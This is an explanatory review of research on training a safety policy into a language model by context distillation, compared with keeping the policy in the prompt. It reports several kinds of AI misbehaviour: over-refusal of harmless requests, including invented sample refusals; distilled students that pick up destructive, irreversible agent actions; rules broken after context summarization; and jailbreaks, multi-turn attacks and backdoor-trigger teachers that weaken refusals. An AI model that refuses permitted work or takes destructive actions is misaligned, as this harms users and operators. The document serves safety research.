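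Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can change a model's answers, even without sampling noise. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of test questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one general test fell by only 2.1 points overall, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, accuracy fell by 26 points after a correction for random sampling.

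Wang and colleagues don't report harm rates for untrained models or for irrelevant text, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from distillation. One of their settings gives a rough baseline. For the medical questions, the prompt they distilled into Qwen3-8B was just "You are a helpful assistant," which has no medical content, and restoring it overturned 3.7% of correct answers. The 16% rate for Llama-3.2-3B is well above that, but the rates for classifying offensive statements, between 4.8% and 7.5%, are not much above it.

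The classification task, which Ye and colleagues also used, is the closest of the four to a safety policy, and its results were the mildest. But it contains no dangerous requests to refuse, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the student's errors became stricter or more lenient. Every result comes from a single training run. Fu and colleagues did train models to refuse, but their students had no safety text in training or in use, so their results don't show the effect of restoring it.

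Policies that call for long answers may be at greater risk than these results suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained student models of three sizes to classify offensive statements, the larger ones had higher harm rates and wrote longer answers. The team conjectures that small differences between the two sets of answers build up over more tokens.

No direct replication seems to exist yet, but research on training agents offers some contrary evidence. *SKILLC* (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks with written instructions called skills. On harder tasks, the agents at first did much better with the instructions. By about step 120 of 180, success rates with and without the instructions were close, and they stayed that way. So a gap isn't inevitable, though even with similar averages, the instructions could still help on some tasks and hurt on others.

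*AutoMaster* (2026) left such instructions in the student's training prompts and removed them only for testing. Its students did better than those trained without the instructions, the opposite of what happened when researchers left image policies in the prompt. This is probably because the teacher's reasoning in the training data refers to the instructions, so a student trained without them has to imitate comments on text that isn't in its prompt.

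### Keeping the policy in the prompt as well

The closest thing to a real case of combining a trained-in policy with a similar prompt is Llama 2, which Meta trained with distilled safety prompts and released with a default safety prompt as well. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on 250 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. The model fully refused 38% of them with the default prompt and 14% without it. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) reports that Meta recommended using no system prompt, to keep false refusals low.

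This fits a double dose but doesn't establish it, because a safety prompt also increases refusals in a model with little safety training. In the same tests, a safety prompt raised full refusals by Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 0.8% to 9.6%. Llama 2's refusals rose by more percentage points, but their odds rose about 4-fold, compared with about 13-fold for Mistral's. The two models were also given different safety prompts.

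*Can we prompt our way to safety*, a small experiment for a Harvard course, found that safety prompts affected over-refusal much less in a model with extra safety training than in one without it. But the safety-trained model already refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests, so it could hardly refuse more.

A developer may still want both the prompt and the trained weights, because a prompt can lose its effect as a conversation gets longer. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) inserted varying amounts of text from Project Gutenberg books between a system prompt and a jailbreak. With enough of this text, a 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attack less well with the prompt than without it. Small sets of add-on weights, trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, kept working at every length they tested. But they tested the prompts and the weights separately,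 so the results don't show whether adding the prompt to the trained weights would help or hurt.

Anyone who plans to use the distilled student with the policy text in its prompt can test it with that text, without it, and with an unrelated text of the same length. If the unrelated text changes as many answers as the policy does, the policy's content probably isn't the cause. *SKILL0* (2026) makes part of this comparison during training, testing an agent with and without each skill file and removing a file only when it no longer helps. A developer could likewise keep Clause 12 in the prompt for as long as it improves the answers.

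Anchoring is risky for developers who expect to edit the policy, because it trains the student to answer as if the clause were absent. If a developer later adds a sentence about veterinary medicines to the clause in the prompt, the student should follow it, but it may have learned to disregard the whole clause. Wang and colleagues didn't test edited texts, so their results don't show whether an anchored student would follow the new sentence.

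## Unwanted behavior picked up from the teacher

Putting Clause 12 in a model's prompt limits the doses it suggests, but may also make the model write more stiffly, attach warnings to harmless answers, or mention "the clause" to a user who has never seen it. A student trained on this model's outputs learns these habits along with the rule.

The loss doesn't distinguish behavior the policy asks for from the teacher's other behavior. Suppose the teacher gives "leaflet" a probability of 0.40 at one point in an answer where the student gives it 0.10, and the same figures apply to "Unfortunately" at another point. The gap is 0.30 in both places, so training with forward KL pushes as hard on "Unfortunately", which the policy clause doesn't ask for, as on "leaflet", which it does. The style shifts that EOPSA filters out are an example of this unrequested behavior. If the teacher is a different model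 from the student, its answers also contain habits that didn't come from the policy text.

### Faults that show in the answers

The table gives invented answers from a student trained on Clause 12.

| Fault | User's message | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Excess refusal | "What does 'mg' mean on a packet of ibuprofen?" | "I can't help with questions about medication." |
| Stock phrase | "How do I descale a kettle?" | "Boil it with vinegar and rinse twice. Your safety matters, so please consult a professional." |
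| Reference to an absent text | "Can I take four tablets?" | "The clause above doesn't let me suggest more than two." |

Llama 2's false refusals are a well-known case of excess refusal. References to an absent text have had less attention, but they can be very common without precautions. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model learning to propose research ideas wrote its own training answers with a guiding rubric in its prompt. When the team took no precautions, every output referred to the rubric, in phrases such as "the rubric says". Several precautions brought the rate close to zero, and at least one brought it to exactly zero, in samples of 50 outputs.

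If the teacher is a reasoning model, telling it not to mention the text may not be enough. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with a teacher that had a rubric for each question. They told the teacher to satisfy the rubric without referring to it, but its reasoning could still allude to particular criteria. They therefore computed the loss only on the final answers, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points. Some of that gain may have other causes, because the student also stops learning from every other difference in the teacher's reasoning.

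This remedy doesn't suit deliberative alignment, which trains on the reasoning so that the student will recall the policy. In that method, a reference to the policy is a fault only if it appears in the answer or misstates the policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that these models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's safety policies. It advises developers to filter or summarize the reasoning before showing it to users.

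### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the main experiment, which goes like this:

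1. The researchers put a sentence such as "You love owls" in the teacher's system prompt.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of random numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the lists and their continuations, without the system prompt. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher.
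5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often develops the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with other kinds of output, such as code and step-by-step reasoning, and with teachers they had given a trait by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

With a prompted teacher, this is context distillation on requests unrelated to the prompt. Evidently a prompt can slightly shift the teacher's probabilities even when it writes number lists, and a student can pick up the pattern from enough examples. The pattern may be simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that in a small model with a fine-tuned teacher, the frequencies of the numbers alone passed on 40% to 92% of the preference that the original lists passed on.

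The effect can be very strong, but it depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. One student was trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix in only one direction. It named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time. A student trained by updating all its weights did so only 3% of the time, and this method needed orders of magnitude more data than a low-rank adapter to instill the preference. Experiments with adapters may therefore overstate the risk for a company that trains all of a model's weights, although such a company probably also uses far more data. The effect also depends on the model. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

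### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer was reliable only when teacher and student started as the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simplified version of it is short. Let the student's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between that change and $\delta$ is

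$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, even when the input is a list of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from a different model, because its $J$ is different.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual form of context distillation, in which the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. The two have the same weights, so $\delta$ is zero. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for this case. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activations, and that training gave the student a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. They also tested 16 animals on one model.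 For four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector couldn't produce the preference even when added directly, and the student didn't acquire the preference either.

If this account is right, hidden transfer should carry a policy's general attitude better than its conditions. Earlier research found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal, so a single vector could plausibly represent caution, but it probably couldn't represent a conditional instruction like "Give the leaflet's range but go no higher". A student model taught Clause 12 might then become warier about car repairs without learning anything more about leaflets. This is a guess, since none of these experiments used a policy text.

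The student may also pick up a slightly different trait from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) prompted teachers to favor one of 30 options, such as a color or a city, and measured how much training raised the student's probability of naming each option. A teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The gains were concentrated among related options in all 30 setups. This is better evidence than the finding that some other option gained more than the teacher's favorite in 75% of 900 cases, because a favorite with 29 rivals would lose to at least one of them 97% of the time by chance. A developer who tests a student only for the trait in the teacher's prompt could miss a related one.

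### Weakened refusals and destructive habits

Most of this evidence comes from prompted teachers, the case closest to context distillation, but it concerns harmless traits such as a fondness for owls. Two studies of dangerous traits altered the teacher by means other than prompting.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to refuse less by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations. They then had it answer about 1,000 harmless requests and trained a student on the answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests then drew an unsafe answer.

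| Strength of steering | Llama-2-7B: teacher / student | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher / student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 / 1 | 23 / 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 / 5 | 59 / 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 / 25 | 83 / 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 / 33 | 92 / 60 |

The team divides the student's rise by the teacher's to get a transfer ratio. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is

$$\frac{60 - 6}{92 - 4} \approx 0.61$$

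Qwen's students got steadily worse as their teachers did. Llama's students barely changed until the teacher was answering almost every harmful request, and then they declined by a quarter to a third as much as the teacher had. The effect of a slightly flawed teacher therefore seems to depend on the model. Some of this transfer may also be ordinary imitation. The team discarded garbled answers but didn't filter out visible signs of reduced caution, such as missing caveats, and it didn't test steering in a random direction.

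In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something, such as a spam account, was the right choice. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports, and a filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "wipe". The student trained on the rest. In ambiguous situations, where archiving a file or flagging an account would also have worked, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The 35.5% figure is uncertain because it averages three training runs with very different results (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%).

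Part of the increase was not specific to deletion. The rate also rose to 16.4% for a student whose teacher had learned unrelated, harmless tasks, apparently because the teachers' short plans taught students to act immediately. This effect nearly disappeared in a second test, where agents could investigate before acting and the software executed their commands. In that test, the biased student still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions on the same tasks.

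When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied, which is a reason to keep the most important prohibitions in the prompt. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not pick up the habit. This fits the idea that conditions transfer poorly, although that teacher had learned its habit less firmly than the others.

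### Refusals that made students less safe

In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, training on o1-mini's refusals made students easier to attack. The teacher answered about 28,000 adversarial requests in ten languages, and the three students were then tested on 3,150 requests from another dataset. The table shows the share they answered unsafely. Its last column comes from a follow-up in which the students trained only on plain refusals.

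| Unsafe answers (%) | Before training | After training on all answers | After training on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The rise for Llama could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of adapters gave a similar result, 19.8%, so the adapters did not cause the rise.

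Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that compound one another. About a third of the answers from the teacher, o1-mini, were "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing, and these may make the student less able to tell which requests to refuse. The students may also have magnified the teacher's weaknesses, as o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test requests. The third proposed cause, which the team considers the most important, is that narrow training erased some of what the students had already learned.

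The follow-up suggests that the boundary answers made the models less safe. Both training sets came from o1-mini, so any hidden weakness in the teacher should have affected both. Training on plain refusals also seems to have caused forgetting, since scores on school mathematics fell about as much as with the full set. With those refusals, though, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started. Gemma still became less safe, so something else must have contributed there.

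This complicates distilling a policy like Clause 12, because the partial help it calls for is a boundary case. Removing such answers from the training data would protect the student but also remove much of the policy. It might be better to keep them and include the reason for each, as deliberative alignment does, since o1-mini's answers came without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

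### Countermeasures and how well they work

Filtering the teacher's answers works best on faults that a judge can recognize. Besides the precautions in *IdeaAnchor*, *GATES* (2026) describes a filter for a teacher that has a document in its prompt. The filter first drops questions that mention the document, then drops any of the teacher's answers that mention it.

Filtering has worked poorly against hidden traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted teachers to love an animal and had them do ten kinds of task, including summarizing news stories. They removed references to the animal with word lists and a GPT-4.1 judge, but students still picked up at least some of the preferences from every kind of task. Dang and colleagues added a judge model that had passed a small accuracy test. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the students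 made destructive choices 41.8% of the time, no less often than before.

Filtering the teacher's outputs might even help pass on the trait. Dang and colleagues' word filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the set of remaining tasks could reflect the teacher's habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter removed little and the habit still transferred.

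OPSA gives the teacher a separate context for harmless requests to reduce excess refusal. Over-refusal is mostly lower with OPSA, but that result reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the separate context. There seems to be no test of whether the separate context reduces hidden transfer.

Using a teacher with a different base model reduces hidden transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer was substantially weaker between different models when the teachers were prompted, and Feng and colleagues found it weak but still present. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's plans, its rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. The trait may not have caused any of this rise, since harmless plans alone raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points. However, a teacher and student with different base models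 differ in more than the clause, so the student also learns the other model's visible habits.

Another option is to penalize the student for drifting from its original predictions. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied a KL penalty at full strength early in training and then gradually reduced it. They prompted the teachers to love an animal and had them write solutions to mathematics problems. On average, the student's probability of naming that animal rose by 0.9 points with the penalty and 3.3 without it, while its mathematics accuracy rose by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

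Feng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that restraining a model's changes strengthens hidden transfer. They mostly restrained the weights rather than the predictions, and they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each setup. But a stronger KL penalty also increased transfer in one of their experiments, so the disagreement isn't settled.

Even if the penalty works, it may not suit context distillation, where the prompted behavior is the goal. In another experiment by Yanagisawa and colleagues, the penalty kept a student from picking up its teacher's French while it learned the mathematics. The same penalty could keep a student from learning Clause 12.

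Testing unrelated behavior can reveal transfer, though it doesn't prevent it. Feng and colleagues recommend testing with everyday requests as well as direct questions. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary answers. For Clause 12, a developer could ask the student about recipes and car repairs and count the warnings in its answers. Comparing it with a control student, trained on the same requests but with answers from a teacher without the clause, would separate the effects of the clause from those of training in general.

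These tests still require someone to guess what to look for. Egan and colleagues have a method that avoids this. They train separate copies of a model on different tasks from one teacher and record how each copy's weights change. Changes that serve a particular task vary from copy to copy, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them. The method estimates the trait's direction as

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

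where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between tasks, so that $S^{-1}$ suppresses whatever varies most. Pushing a student far along this direction made it mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

The tests covered only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. With a policy-prompted teacher, the behavior the developer wants would also appear in every copy. The method might therefore find a direction that combines the policy with any unwanted trait, and removing that direction could undo the distillation.

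## How well a trained-in policy survives attack and further training

A student that follows Clause 12 in ordinary tests may still stop following it under pressure from a determined user, late in a long conversation, or after someone fine-tunes it for another task. A model with the clause in its prompt can fail in different ways under the same conditions, but few studies test both in the same way.

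### Adversarial requests

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how researchers judge the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when software judged the answers by keywords, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded them for harm.

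The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model approves four tablets in 2% of its answers to a request. If each answer is independent, a user who asks 75 times will get approval at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{75} \approx 0.78$$

When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, the attack success rate reached 50% even with the language model as judge. They suggest that safety training makes unsafe answers less likely without ruling them out.

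Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, and their results are mixed. The *PolicyAlign* students resisted attacks better than the same models with the policy in the prompt, but the 8-billion-parameter SGASA student resisted them less well than its prompted teacher. Students trained with either SGASA or OPSA remained vulnerable to attacks that adapt to their target.

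*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and training more directly, though for personality rather than safety. The team wrote short constitutions for 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. A larger model answered requests with a constitution in its prompt, and the team then trained three small models to prefer those answers to the ones they gave without a constitution. The small models then described their own character and talked with copies of themselves, and the team trained them on the resulting 12,000 transcripts.

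The researchers next told the models to step out of character, in eight different wordings, and had a classifier guess the persona from each answer. On average, the trained models stayed in character best. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like generic assistants. Some of this may be reasonable, since a prompted persona is role-play and the user has asked the model to stop, but that reason doesn't apply when a user asks a model to ignore Clause 12.

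In another test, the original model answered first in its usual voice, and a trained model then continued the conversation. After distillation alone, the classifier recognized the intended persona with scores of 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Further training on the self-descriptions raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.95. Distilled behavior can therefore weaken when earlier answers in the conversation don't fit it, and more training can correct much of that.

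Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested resistance to hostile prompts in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations and graded the model's answers to these against written criteria for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A prompt telling the model to give misleading medical guidance then lowered its average score on health tests from 0.455 to 0.336. The same prompt lowered the score of a model with the same amount of standard training from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the first model hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts. Neither model had a protective policy in its prompt, so the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't show how training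 compares with prompting.

### Long conversations

A prompted policy stays near the start of the context as the conversation grows, and some models then follow parts of it less often. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Some required something, such as an incident number in every answer, and others banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns had almost no independent effect. Gemma 4 31B barely broke any rules, so this decay doesn't occur in every model.

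Clause 12 contains both requirements and prohibitions. Gamage does not test whether dosage rules behave like formatting rules, but if they do, a model deep in a long conversation might still cite the leaflet, as required, while approving four tablets, which is forbidden. A reviewer who checked only for the citation would miss the failure.

A policy in the context can also be lost when a long-running agent summarizes its earlier history to save space. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that tempted them to break a rule they had read earlier. None broke the rule while it was still fully visible in the context. After one round of summarizing, they broke it in 30% of runs, nearly always when the summary had omitted the rule.

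Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for norms such as not deleting a production database, which models often refuse to break even without a rule. This is indirect evidence for training a policy in, because behavior already in the weights doesn't depend on the summary. But there are easier remedies than training. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, and restating the rule after each summary, which takes about 47 tokens, brought them back to zero.

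*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety fell from near-complete in the opening turns to roughly 45% by depth 11. It fell as low as 15% for one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. These figures don't separate trained-in safety from prompted safety.

### Constitutional adapters

The September 2026 study by Lowet and Kurzeja compares prompts with something between a prompt and retrained weights. An adapter is a small set of numbers that software adds to a model's existing weights, which stay frozen. The constitutional adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to

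$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

The product $B_C A_C$ is a correction learned from documents based on Claude's constitution, and $B_K A_K$ is one learned from control documents, which come from a handbook on careful work that contains no ethics. Subtracting $B_K A_K$ is meant to remove the style and format changes that both sets of documents cause. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

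Each matrix in the main model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about 10.5 million entries, but one correction needs only 26,624 numbers because $A$ and $B$ are long and thin. The adapter changes eight matrices and is less than 0.01% the size of the model.

Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents for each set, and none contained a jailbreak. About a ninth of the constitutional text is advice conversations whose answers Claude wrote with a section of the constitution in its prompt. Training on those answers without the section is ordinary context distillation. The rest of the text is stories about AI characters who behave as the constitution describes.

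An adapter, like a prompt, is easy to attach, remove or strengthen for a single conversation. It also affects the computation at every token and takes up no room in the context, as retrained weights do.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged from the published results. "Constitution only" is the adapter without the control subtracted.

| Attack success on Qwen3.5-4B (%) | No defense | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Adapter, constitution only | Full adapter |
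|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed attacks in a single message | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 75 random variants of each request | 76 | 16 | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 44 | 26 | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| Two attacks over many turns | 97 | 93 | 95 | 83 | 67 |

Prompts protected well against single-message attacks but offered almost no protection against attacks that built up over many turns. The full adapter did much better against the multi-turn attacks, though two-thirds of them still succeeded.

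The long-context test added up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book. As the added text grew, prompts went from helping to doing worse than no prompt, while the adapters kept working. Without any defense, the model resisted 45% of attacks with no added text and 36% with the most.

The researchers attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on previous tokens, because earlier work found that models attend less to a system prompt as a conversation grows. A simpler method that adds one fixed "refusal" vector to the model's activations at every token also held up, which supports this explanation because the method contains nothing from the constitution. But fading attention explains only why a prompt would stop helping, not why it eventually did harm.

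This test used a single family of attacks, and the adapters' effects were generally weaker and more variable on three other small models. The full adapter also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered its scores on programming and tool use. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't compare adapters with retraining all the weights, so the results don't show that a fully trained-in policy would hold up equally well in a long context. Such a policy would also act at every token, though, which seems to be the property that matters.

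### Distilled soft prompts

A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that come before the user's message, in place of the vectors for an ordinary prompt's words. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words. The model's weights stay the same.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, used soft prompts to make small models safer on phones. Their teacher is a pair of models rather than a model with a written policy. One model answers, and a guard model substitutes a fixed refusal for any answer it classifies as unsafe. The student is the answering model with 100 soft-prompt vectors and no guard model.

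One of their losses targets the total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two systems' probabilities over all possible answers. For any kind of answer, such as a refusal,

$$|p_T - p_S| \le D_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

If the distance between teacher and student is 0.05, their refusal rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. This is a tighter guarantee than KL divergence gives, although training with KL worked about as well in practice.

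The guard model raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama's share of safe answers from 71% to 99%, but it roughly doubled the memory and computation. Soft prompts improved two larger models' safety on harmful requests by about 20%, with less than 1% more memory and less than 10% more computation. On a set of jailbreaks, the gain was only a little over 5%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 52.2% to 49.6%.

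Like an ordinary prompt, a soft prompt sits at the start of the context, so a long conversation might weaken it in the same way. There seems to be no published test of this.

### Later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for a new job, such as summarizing invoices, and this can undo its safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews earlier research on this problem. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that the damage occurs even when the new training data is harmless. In 2024, they argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Fu and colleagues later found that a safety prompt also has most of its effect on those tokens.

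This would make refusals fragile. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "I can't" 95% of the time and with "Sure" otherwise, so the odds of refusal are 19 to 1. Invoice summaries never open with a refusal, so training on them favors helpful openings in general. If that training multiplies the odds of "Sure" by 20, the model will refuse only 49% of the time. If it had originally refused 99.9% of the time, it would still refuse 98% of the time after the same change.

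The review also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a model quickly drifts back toward its earlier behavior because pretraining used far more data than safety training. A distilled policy could be especially prone to this drift because its training set can be small. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained on only 6,400 answers.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt, then adding the prompt when people use the model. This preserves more safety than using the same prompt for both, plausibly because fine-tuning changes behavior most in the context it used, and the safety prompt creates a different context. Research on inoculation prompting found a similar dependence on context. However, the method may not suit a distilled student, because restoring a distilled text often made models worse in the experiments on context-induced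 degradation.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a newer explanation, arguing that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that directs the model toward refusal. This would explain why refusals break so easily and why developers can often recover them.

Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapter is a recent example of harmless training data weakening a model's defenses. Its training documents cover subjects such as gardening and home repair. When the researchers attached this adapter by itself, attacks in which another model rewrites the request succeeded about 99% of the time, up from 44%. Applying the adapter in reverse also weakened the defenses, so it hadn't simply learned the opposite of refusing. Perhaps many kinds of change to the weights disturb refusals, whatever the new data is about. The setup differed somewhat from ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers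 trained the adapter on the pretrained model and then attached it to the finished assistant.

Tests on models trained with written standards are rarer. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both their trait-trained model and a version from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell afterward.

| Drop in score after harmful fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After trait training |
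|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training did much more to stop the damage from spreading than to protect medical advice itself. That is discouraging for a rule like Clause 12, which covers the same subject as the harmful data. The comparison also doesn't show that the traits themselves made the difference, because a long run of any reinforcement learning might make behavior harder to change.

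Evidence on other methods is indirect. In the study of constitutional midtraining, the reduction in blackmail survived later training, but three other benefits did not. For deliberative alignment, Pathmanathan and Huang found that student models' unsafe answers resembled their old behavior even after reinforcement learning. If the models retain the old behavior, a little more fine-tuning might bring it back, but this is a guess.

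No published study seems to compare a prompted policy with a distilled one after the same fine-tuning. Researchers could put Clause 12 in one model's prompt and train it into another model, fine-tune both on the same invoices, and count how often each approves four tablets. The prompted model would have an advantage because fine-tuning can't change the text of the clause, though it can change how well the model follows it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would be a good model for a similar test of deliberative alignment.

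### Openly released weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, a policy trained into them comes with every copy. Whoever runs the model controls the prompt, so anyone running Llama 2 could delete Meta's safety prompt. A soft prompt or an adapter is a separate file that a user can choose not to load, unless the developer merges the adapter into the weights before release.

Someone who can retrain the model can also train the policy away. STAR-1 made a small model much safer in under an hour, and there is little reason to think that undoing such training would be much harder. A trained-in policy therefore protects mainly against people who carelessly leave out a safety prompt or who cannot retrain the model.

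A trained-in policy doesn't reliably protect people who fine-tune the model for innocent reasons. A company that trains a model on invoices could remove the effect of Clause 12 without noticing, because its own tests wouldn't include questions about tablets. The company would need to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, which is easier if the original developer has published the policy and the tests along with the weights.

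A developer that keeps its weights private has more options. It can keep the clause in a system prompt that users can't delete, inspect customers' training data, and attach an adapter after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of their adapters on pretrained models and found that they still worked on the finished assistants. An adapter could plausibly work on a customer's fine-tuned model too, but they didn't test this.
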